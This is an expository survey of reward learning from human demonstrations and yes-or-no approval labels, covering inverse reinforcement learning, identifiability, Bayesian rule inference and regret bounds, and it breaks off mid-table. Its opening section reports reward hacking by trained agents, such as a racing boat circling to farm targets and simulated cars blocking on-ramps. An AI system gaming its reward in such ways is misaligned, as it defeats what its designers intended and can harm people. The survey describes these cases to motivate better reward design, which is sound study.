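# Learning reward models from demonstrations and yes-or-no approval of whole behaviours

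## Demonstrations, approval labels and the reward to be learned

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program uses what people do and accept to estimate what they want. The estimate is a function that scores each piece of behaviour, and the program then looks for behaviour that scores well. The two most important kinds of evidence here are demonstrations and approval labels. A demonstration is a recording of a person carrying out the task. To give an approval label, a person watches the machine attempt the task and answers yes or no to whether the attempt was acceptable.

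### Why learn a reward at all

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to specify the reward, and people are bad at writing down one that produces the behaviour they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's own score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes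 a designer who wants traffic to flow and so rewards the mean speed of the cars, which the cars can raise by blocking the on-ramps. The usual remedy is to edit the reward, retrain the agent and check its behaviour again, which is slow and takes expertise that most people who know the task do not have.

Language models can now do much of this editing. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the rewards they write typically far surpass those that people write, at least on benchmarks. The paper also shows that agents can score well on these benchmarks while behaving badly. A simulated care robot, trained on such a reward to scratch a patient's itch, scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's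 reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the result depends little on their taste, because a scripted humanoid that hopped along facing backwards earned a comparable score.

The alternative is to leave the reward unspecified and infer it from people. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than behaviour learned by behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions directly. A small change in the environment can make the copied behaviour useless, while the reward may only need to be extended to the new situations. However, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, point out that demonstrations from one environment mix information about the reward with the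 quirks of that environment, and that rewards learned from them often fail elsewhere.

### States, trajectories and returns

Take a robot that lays a table with a plate, a bowl and a fork. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here which objects are already in place. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as placing the bowl. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from the empty table to the last object. A *policy* is how the robot chooses an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

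The *reward* r(s, a) is the number that goes with taking action a in state s, and the *return* is the total over a trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ with H steps as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If three steps earn 1, 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. With γ = 1 it is a plain sum.

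A reward that depends only on the current state and action is *Markovian*. Some tasks need a score that also depends on what happened earlier, so several methods score the whole trajectory. In both cases, a *reward model* is a learned function that stands in for the person's judgement and can score behaviour that nobody has looked at. In the simplest case it gives only two scores, acceptable and unacceptable, and is then a rule about trajectories, called a *task specification*.

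### The two signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice. The person picks one trajectory out of all those they could have produced, so the trajectories they did not pick are also part of the evidence. Nobody lists these alternatives, so the learner has to assume what they were, and it can be wrong. For example, someone steering a robot arm with a clumsy remote control may be unable to produce the smooth motion they want. If the learner counts smooth motion among the alternatives, it will infer that the person prefers jerky motion.

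For an approval label, a person judges a trajectory that they did not produce, usually one from the robot, and gives a single bit, with L(τ) = 1 for acceptable and L(τ) = 0 for unacceptable. Kaufmann and colleagues class this as critique, in which a person judges one piece of behaviour on its own. The person need not be able to do the task, but a "no" does not show what would have been better.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, used both signals and assumed that every demonstration is acceptable. Under that assumption, a demonstration and a "yes" to a trajectory the robot chose both show that the trajectory is acceptable, but the demonstration also shows that the person chose it over others.

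People also give machines several other signals that are easy to confuse with these. The table follows the definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) and gives the approval label its own row.

| Signal | Who produces the behaviour | What the person gives | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | A trajectory | Everything else the person could have done |
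| Approval label | Usually the machine | Yes or no | The person's standard of what is acceptable |
| Pairwise comparison | Usually the machine, twice | Which of two is better, or a tie | The other trajectory |
| Rating | Usually the machine | A number, such as 1 to 10 | The person's own scale |
| Correction | The machine, then the person | A changed trajectory | The behaviour it replaces |

Metz and colleagues count a yes-or-no verdict as a rating with only two values. A comparison is different because it only ranks two trajectories, and the person might approve of both or neither. The literature uses "binary" for both kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, uses "binary preferences" to mean choices between two behaviours. Corrections resemble demonstrations because the person supplies the behaviour, but they support a weaker conclusion.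 *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) states the standard assumption that the corrected behaviour is better than what the robot was about to do, though it may not be the person's ideal.

### The noisy-choice assumption

People slip, get tired and misjudge, so what they show or answer is evidence about the reward and not proof of it. Most methods model the slips in the same way: the probability that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its reward. The usual name for this is Boltzmann rationality. If C is the set of options and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, then

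$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here β, the rationality parameter, is zero or more. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and the choice carries no information. With two options whose rewards differ by one point, the person picks the better one with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other. Since only the product of β and r enters the formula, we cannot tell from these choices whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Methods have to fix one of the two scales by convention.

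The set C depends on the signal. For a comparison, it contains two trajectories, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person might have produced. Three objects can be placed in 6 orders, and ten objects in more than 3.6 million. For the continuous motion of an arm, the sum covers infinitely many trajectories, so practical methods approximate it.

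An approval label is harder to treat as a choice, because the person has seen only one trajectory. Jeon and colleagues draw on psychology studies, which have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat "yes" as choosing the robot's trajectory over the one the person expected, and "no" as choosing the expected one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead compares the trajectory's score with a threshold. In both cases, the learner needs an expectation or a threshold that it does not observe to interpret the label.

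Jeon and colleagues derive the assumption as the least committal model of a person whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that it misses much of human decision-making but credits it with making mistakes more likely when two options are close in reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to estimate the rewards perfectly to err in exactly this pattern. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical problem in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A single fixed β treats errors as random, but cognitive biases push many people the same way, and more data will not average that out. They propose lowering β for individual comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased. The formula remains in use mainly because it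 is simple and works with almost any signal.

### Bayes' rule

The noisy-choice formula runs from a reward to a choice, and the learner needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this. The learner gives each candidate reward a probability before seeing the evidence (the *prior*), multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

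$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The result is called the *posterior*. Suppose two candidates are equally likely at first, and β = 1. One scores X a point above Y, and the other does the reverse. If the person picks X, the probability of the candidate that scores X higher rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second, independent choice of X raises it to 0.88.

### Three rules for one table

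The candidates can also be rules. Suppose that the robot places the plate, the bowl and the fork one at a time, each once and in its correct spot, and that it considers three possibilities:

- **Rule A:** all three objects, in any order. All 6 orders are acceptable.
- **Rule B:** all three objects, with the plate before the bowl. The 3 acceptable orders are plate–bowl–fork, plate–fork–bowl and fork–plate–bowl.
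- **Rule C:** exactly plate, bowl, fork. Only 1 order is acceptable.

The teacher means B, but the robot does not know this. The objects come from an example by Shah and colleagues, whose rules differ slightly. The dinner-table task in *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) has a physical reason for such an order, because the plates and the bowl sit in a stack.

Every order that satisfies C also satisfies B, and every order that satisfies B also satisfies A, so the robot can learn a rule that is too loose or too strict. If it settles on A, it accepts three unacceptable orders. If it settles on C, it never uses an order the teacher would reject, but it rules out two good orders and can't proceed when the fork is the only object within reach. Shah and colleagues describe learning too strict a rule as a known risk of using demonstrations alone. The teacher has to show or judge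 the whole trajectory, because the finished table looks the same after all six orders.

Kinds of feedback differ in how much they convey about the reward. When Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards more than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops did, though comparisons did better with unlimited data. They did not test plain approval labels. There is also evidence that learning from successes alone works poorly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three robot reward models whose training relied heavily on successful behaviour. The models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid,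 and the models continued to give high rewards. These results are a reason to collect verdicts on failures as well as demonstrations, although the human judgements in this test were graded scores, not yes-or-no labels.

The other question is which temporal rules a learner can recover from a few demonstrations and a set of yes-or-no labels. "Plate before bowl" is about as simple as a temporal rule gets. People also want some things never to happen, to happen twice, or to happen within a minute of something else.

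## What a demonstration reveals about the reward, and what it leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual way to infer a reward from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrated behaviour scores well and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. They suggested picking the reward that separates the demonstrated behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. But real demonstrations contain mistakes, so there may be no reward that makes them clearly better than everything else, and later methods used probabilistic models for this reason.

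### From demonstrations to a reward

Many IRL methods describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a taxi driver, the features of a stretch of road could be its length, its speed limit and its number of lanes. Adding up the features along a trajectory τ gives the totals f(τ), and the return is θ·f(τ), where θ is the vector of unknown weights.

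Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these totals to imitate a demonstrator without determining the weights. If the learner's trajectories have the same average totals as the demonstrator's, both earn the same return, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of trajectories have the same average totals, and matching alone gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

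Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond the match. When every action has a certain outcome, the result is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau'))$$

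This is the noisy-choice formula again, with every possible trajectory as an option and β included in the weights. The learner searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It computes the average totals that its current weights predict, subtracts them from the demonstrated totals, moves the weights in the direction of the difference, and repeats.

Suppose a driver has three routes that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 miles of motorway. Out of seven trips, the driver takes the first route once, the second twice and the third four times, an average of 1.43 miles per trip. The learner starts with a weight of zero on motorway miles, so it gives each route a probability of 1/3 and predicts an average of 1 mile. That is too low, so it raises the weight. At a weight of 0.69, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the fitting stops because the predicted average is also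 1.43 miles.

The normalising term Z stops the learner from making the demonstrations look more probable just by raising the reward of every trajectory. A reward therefore fits well only if it scores the demonstrated trajectories above the alternatives. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it gives each of the three routes a probability of only 1/3.

Z also covers whole trajectories, which matters because normalising over the actions available at each step, as some earlier methods did, can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. A driver with no preference among them should take each a third of the time, but the step-by-step model gives 50 percent to the route that starts on its own road and 25 percent to each of the others. It also gives different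 figures for the return trip.

They tested both kinds of model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, the most probable route under their model shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The step-by-step models reached 77 to 78 percent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, which both kinds of model do, and the better normalisation added a little.

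Economists explain the same formula differently. In their models, a person always picks the best action, but part of each action's value is known only to that person. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions the two accounts predict exactly the same trajectories. If a teacher sometimes puts the fork down first, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the choice was random or the teacher had a reason, such as the fork being closer.

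### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

More data does not remove the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain, several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. The name for this is *partial identifiability*, and the rewards that fit make up the *feasible set*. If the demonstrator is optimal, every reward in the set has the form

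$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a)$$

where s' is the next state. V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be zero or any positive amount for the others, within whatever range the rewards are allowed to have.

The terms with V are known as potential shaping, and they change when reward arrives without changing which behaviour is best. In the table-setting task, we could add 5 points for placing the plate and subtract 5 for placing the last object. Every order includes both adjustments, so we can't tell from demonstrations whether they are part of the reward. They do no harm while the task stays the same. But if we give the reward to a robot that can also pick the plate up again, it could earn 5 points each time it puts the plate back, like the boat that kept circling for the same targets.

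The size of the penalty ζ is a different kind of unknown. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, illustrate it with a state in which the demonstrator takes one action and never the other. We learn that the first action is at least as good as the second, but not how much better it is. If a teacher never starts with the bowl, starting with it could be slightly untidy or could break the plate.

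Noise in the demonstrations helps a little, because how often people take a worse action is evidence of how much worse it is. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even a noisy demonstrator's behaviour can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or determine the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), adversarial methods, which train a policy and a reward together, generally can't solve the problem without stronger assumptions, such as a reward that depends only on the state.

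How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They instead look for the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. Their approach also measures that loss, and if it is too high, one can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

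Collecting demonstrations in several environments can shrink the set of possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the learned reward will transfer to new environments even though the demonstrations still don't determine a unique reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that works through a sequence of tasks and gets a new demonstration only when its behaviour surprises the person.

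Another way is to add a different signal. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop to a person. The demonstrated path might mean that the robot should stay near the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. *Masked IRL* adds an instruction in everyday language, such as "Stay away", uses a language model to work out which parts of the state matter, and penalises the reward model if its output depends on the rest. In simulation, a method that only gave the reward model the instruction as an input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

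### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Imperfect demonstrators can be useful because they do things that the best one never does. Suppose a second person takes the other action in Poiani and colleagues' example, and we know that this action is at most 0.1 worse. The gap between the two actions is then between 0 and 0.1, whereas before it could have been as large as 1. Poiani and colleagues' method still needs one optimal demonstrator.

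Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that a demonstrator be optimal. Instead, someone declares a limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator does enough that earlier ones did not and has a tight enough limit. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the set of rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator, even if no demonstrator in the data is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators cover enough behaviour between them.

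The first test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. The error was the gap between the highest value possible under the learned reward and the value that reward gave to the truly best behaviour. Going from 1 to 20 demonstrators reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method raises the reward of whatever people do often, including the mistakes they share. In a second test, a small language model learned from one to five demonstrators, who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. Averaged over the five numbers of demonstrators, the resulting model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy. With all five demonstrators, the figure was 75 percent.

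However, someone has to know the limits, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it always stays in the set. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline known or assumed to be much worse. The learner therefore still needs information about bad behaviour that the demonstrations do not contain.

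### Why narrow rules gain more

The same reasoning applies when the candidates are rules. The robot is considering three: any order (A, 6 acceptable orders), plate before bowl (B, 3 orders), and exactly plate, bowl, fork (C, 1 order). The teacher means B. If the teacher picks at random among the acceptable orders, a rule with n acceptable orders gives each a probability of 1/n. A demonstration that fits several rules therefore favours the narrowest, which is known as the *size principle*.

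One demonstration of plate, bowl, fork has a likelihood of 1/6 under A, 1/3 under B and 1 under C. With equal priors, we divide each likelihood by their sum, 1.5, to get posteriors of 11, 22 and 67 percent. For a second identical demonstration, we square the likelihoods before dividing by their new sum, and the posterior of C rises to 88 percent.

| Demonstrations seen | A: any order | B: plate before bowl | C: exact order |
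|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Plate–bowl–fork | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| The same, twice | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| The same, three times | 0.4% | 4% | 96% |

The teacher likes to put the fork down last, and the robot has turned this habit into a requirement.

The size principle follows from the normalising term Z. If acceptable orders earn 1, the others earn 0 and the teacher never errs, the maximum-entropy model spreads its probability evenly over the acceptable orders. The effect is weaker if the teacher does err. At β = 1, one demonstration raises the probability of C only to 46 percent. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) derives a similar likelihood from how often random actions would satisfy a rule. Random placement satisfies A always, B half the time and C one time in six, so satisfying C is the least likely to happen by chance and counts the most in its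 favour. Shah and colleagues also base their likelihood for logical rules on the size principle.

Whether the size principle holds depends on how the teacher chose the examples. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, contrast two assumptions. Under strong sampling, the examples are random draws from the acceptable cases, so the principle holds. Under weak sampling, an example shows only that it is itself acceptable, so all three rules would stay at 33 percent however often the teacher repeated the same order. In their two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed something in between.

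### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations contain no negative examples unless someone records failures on purpose. Without such recordings, the robot's only evidence that placing the bowl first is wrong is that no teacher does it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many bowl-first demonstrations would be expected if that order were acceptable.

Mistakes by the demonstrator can also badly mislead the robot. If the robot assumes that the demonstrator never errs, a single slip in which the bowl goes down first rules out both B and C and leaves A with a probability of 100 percent. If it instead allows for a 5 percent chance of a slip, spread evenly over the orders that a rule forbids, the slip favours A over B by 10 to 1. Each correct demonstration favours B over A by only 1.9 to 1, so it takes four of them to outweigh one slip.

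This calculation also assumes that we know how often the teacher slips. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any IRL method needs a model of how behaviour depends on preferences, and that no simple model is likely to capture that relationship fully.

Finally, demonstrations contain no data on the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. A teacher who follows B never leaves the bowl alone on the table. If the robot does, behavioural cloning has no action to copy, so it gives no guidance on whether to take the bowl off and start again or carry on. A learned reward does give the state a score, but that score comes from features whose value the robot learned in other situations. If the score is too high, a planner that maximises the reward will steer towards the state. Kim and colleagues suggest penalising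 rewards that make unvisited states and actions look optimal. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also count against a good action that nobody demonstrated.

### Would more varied demonstrations help?

The obvious way to address the problem of habits is to collect more varied demonstrations. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) argues that a larger set of demonstrations is more likely to include one that breaks an incorrect narrow rule, which then sharply lowers the rule's posterior probability.

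In the table example, this works well if the teacher varies the order. Suppose the teacher uses the three orders allowed by B equally often. The chance that five demonstrations all follow plate, bowl, fork is 1 in 243, and any other order eliminates C. Only A and B then remain, and every demonstration doubles the odds in favour of B. The probability of B is 80 percent after two demonstrations and 97 percent after five.

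Repeated demonstrations can mislead the robot if the teacher has a habit. If the teacher uses the favourite order nine times out of ten, there is a 59 percent chance that five demonstrations will all be the same, and the robot will then be more than 99 percent sure of C. We could have the robot give repeats less weight, as Navarro and colleagues' mixed model does. If it assumes that each demonstration has only a 50 percent chance of being a random draw from the acceptable orders, it will be 79 percent sure of C after two identical demonstrations, instead of 88 percent. This slows the error, but each repeat still makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

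The demonstrations also have to vary in the right way. Suppose the robot considers a fourth candidate, rule D, which requires only that the plate come first and so allows two orders. If the teacher shows each of those orders once, that rules out C, but D then has a probability of 64 percent, B 29 percent and A 7 percent. Only a demonstration that starts with the fork can rule out D. The more rules the robot considers, the more near misses like D there are, and Hwang and colleagues note that diverse demonstrations are costly and hard to collect.

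Even perfect variety within B can't show whether the teacher requires the plate to go down before the bowl. A teacher who accepts any order but always happens to put the plate down first would produce the same demonstrations. The robot prefers B only because it assumes that a teacher who accepts any order would sometimes have put the bowl down first. To check whether the order matters, someone has to put the bowl down first and see whether the teacher objects.

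## What a yes-or-no label on a whole trajectory reveals

Suppose the robot puts the bowl down first and the teacher says no. If the teacher never errs, this answer rules out A, the rule that accepts any order. Demonstrations could only make A less likely, not rule it out. B (plate before bowl) and C (exactly plate, bowl, fork) both remain because they forbid putting the bowl first. If the robot then places fork, plate, bowl and the teacher says yes, that rules out C, so the robot has identified B as the right rule with two labels.

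How much a label reveals depends on which trajectory the person judges. All three rules accept plate, bowl, fork, so a yes to that order leaves each rule as likely as before. The same order raised the probability of C from 33 to 67 percent when it was a demonstration, but the size principle does not apply when the robot chooses the order.

### The logistic label model

To allow for slips, most of the theory treats approval as a matter of probability. The standard model, which Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, use, describes each trajectory by a list of known features φ(τ) and gives each feature an unknown weight. The probability of a yes is

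$$P(L(\tau)=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot\phi(\tau))}$$

The weighted sum w·φ(τ) is the trajectory's score. A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of approval, a score of 1 means 73 percent, and a score of 3 means 95 percent. To model a strict or lenient judge, we can add a feature that is the same for every trajectory, and its weight shifts the threshold for approval. If the features add up over the steps, the weights define a reward for each step and the score is the return. The chance of approval follows the same noisy-choice formula as before, with the trajectory and a fixed standard as the two options.

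To fit the weights, the learner minimises the regularised cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where y_i is the label on trajectory i and p_i is the model's probability of a yes. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the answers that the person actually gave. The last term penalises large weights.

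Suppose the robot uses two features. The first is +1 if the plate goes down before the bowl and −1 otherwise. The second is +1 if the fork goes down last and −1 otherwise. The table shows how the fit changes as labels come in.

| Labels so far | Weight on plate before bowl | Weight on fork last | Predicted approval of plate–fork–bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Plate–bowl–fork: yes | 0.34 | 0.34 | 50% |
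| Also bowl–plate–fork: no | 0.67 | 0 | 66% |
| Also plate–fork–bowl: yes, and fork–bowl–plate: no | 1.04 | 0 | 74% |

The first approved order has both features, so each gets equal credit. The second order also ends with the fork, but the teacher rejects it. The fork therefore can't explain the difference, so all the credit goes to the plate.

The final prediction is only 74 percent because of the penalty. "Plate before bowl" fits all four labels, so without the penalty a larger weight would always fit them better, and the weight would grow without limit. With 20 labels in the same pattern, the prediction would rise to 89 percent.

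### How much information a label carries

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a yes is p, the limit is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A yes-or-no label carries about 0.47 bits of information when 90 percent of attempts get the same verdict, and 0.08 bits when 99 percent do. Mistakes by the judge also reduce the information. If both answers are equally likely but one answer in ten is a mistake, a label carries 0.53 bits about the person's real standard.

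This sets a minimum number of labels. Telling three equally likely rules apart takes 1.58 bits, so one label is not enough, and the two in the opening example were the minimum. If any set of the six orders could be the acceptable set, there would be 64 possible rules and the robot would need at least six labels, one per order. A demonstration can carry more information than a label because it is one choice out of many. It can carry at most 2.6 bits for three objects and almost 22 bits for ten, though it carries far less if the teacher habitually uses the same order.

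The shortage of information is worst at the start. If random behaviour succeeds once in 100 attempts, the first approval takes 100 attempts on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 attempts all fail. Before the first approval, the robot knows a little about what to avoid and nothing about what works. A robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 also gets only 0.08 bits per label. Labels on typical attempts carry the most information when the robot succeeds about half the time.

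### Working out which step earned the label

To improve, the robot has to work out which of its steps led to the verdict. This is the credit assignment problem. It is easiest to see in the setting of *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), where the robot receives the sum of its step rewards, plus some noise, at the end of each attempt. The robot knows how often it took each action in each state, so each attempt gives it one linear equation in the unknown step rewards. It estimates the rewards from these equations by least squares.

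Suppose a robot can wipe the table, set out plates and light a candle. Wiping and plates together earn 5, wiping and the candle earn 3, and plates and the candle earn 4. Then wiping must be worth 2, plates 3 and the candle 1, even though nobody scored the steps individually.

If the robot always wipes the table before it sets out plates, the equations contain only the sum of those two rewards. The sum is 5, but the split could be 2 and 3, or 5 and 0, and more data of the same kind will not determine which. Least squares with a small penalty gives each step about 2.5, just as the logistic fit gave both features 0.34 after one label. A wrong split matters only when the robot evaluates a policy that does one step without the other.

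In general, the robot needs as many independent combinations of steps as there are unknown rewards. This is also true with yes-or-no labels, but each label gives much less information than an equation. If two attempts differ in only one step and get opposite labels, that step explains the difference, unless the judge made a mistake. If they differ in five steps, any one of the five could be responsible, or several together.

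A pass-or-fail label can reveal less about earlier steps than later ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers processes in which only the final state is checked and every stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. The information the check provides about a step then shrinks exponentially with the number of stages that follow it. In one example, each stage preserves at most 85 percent of the signal, and 10,000 test results are enough to assess only the last 47 stages. Doubling the number of tests adds about four stages. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps little if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of repeats provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

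This result applies less directly to a person who watches the whole attempt and can reject it because a bowl was put down too early. The exponential loss comes from judging only the end state, so a judge who watches the whole trajectory avoids it, as long as they notice the mistake and remember it.

### Learning from one label per episode

Theorists measure how far a robot falls short while learning by its *regret*. The shortfall in each attempt, or episode, is the expected result of the best possible policy minus that of the policy the robot used. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls. If the robot never improves, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, N. If regret grows as √N, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

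Chatterji and colleagues prove that √N regret is achievable with one yes-or-no label per episode when the goal is to collect as many approvals as possible. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of a fixed length H, and labels that follow the logistic model. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the weight vector at most B. The robot knows the features and B, but not the weights or how its actions change the state.

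Before each episode, their algorithm refits the weights by cross-entropy and uses its past experience to estimate where each action leads. It then chooses the policy with the highest *optimistic* chance of approval, which is the estimated chance plus a bonus for unfamiliar features and for actions it has rarely tried. If the optimism is justified, the robot does well. If it is not, the robot learns something about a part of the task it did not understand. With high probability, the regret is at most

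$$\tilde{O}\Big(\big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,(d^3 + B^{3/2})\big]\sqrt{N} + (H+S)HSA\Big)$$

for S states, A actions and d features, where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The term to watch is κ, which measures how flat the logistic curve can get and grows like exp(B). It is about 10 when B is 2 and about 22,000 when B is 10. The guarantee therefore has the right shape in N but can be very weak when scores lie far from the threshold.

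Finding the optimistic policy can also take too much computation, partly because the best policy may need to remember earlier steps. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for features that add up over the steps, as long as the robot can reach situations that test every combination of features. It deliberately explores in some episodes. Its regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many episodes.

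Efroni and colleagues also obtain square-root regret when the robot receives the noisy sum of rewards. If the robot knows how its actions change the state, an optimistic algorithm achieves regret of order SAH√N but is computationally hard to run. Thompson sampling, which needs less computation, adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the result were true. Its regret is of order (SA)^(3/2)H√N, or S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N if the robot must also learn the effects of its actions and SA is at least H. None of these bounds contains an exponential factor like κ. That factor is the main addition to the regret bound from reducing a total to a yes or a no, though the two settings differ in other ways too.

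### What shorter segments buy

One remedy is to ask for a label on each part of the attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) splits an episode into m equal segments and assumes that the chance of a yes for each is a logistic function of the rewards in that segment. It analyses small tasks where every state can be listed. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to large or continuous state spaces and assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of d known features. In both papers the goal is to maximise total reward, and the labels are only evidence about that reward.

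If each step's reward is between −r_max and r_max, the upper bounds on regret contain the factor exp(H·r_max/2m). Liu and colleagues also prove that, on some tasks, every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\,\sqrt{Nm}$$

so the exponential factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The table shows its size for episodes of 100 steps and a maximum step reward of 0.5, the values Du and colleagues used in their experiments.

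| Labels per episode | Steps per segment | Largest possible segment reward | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
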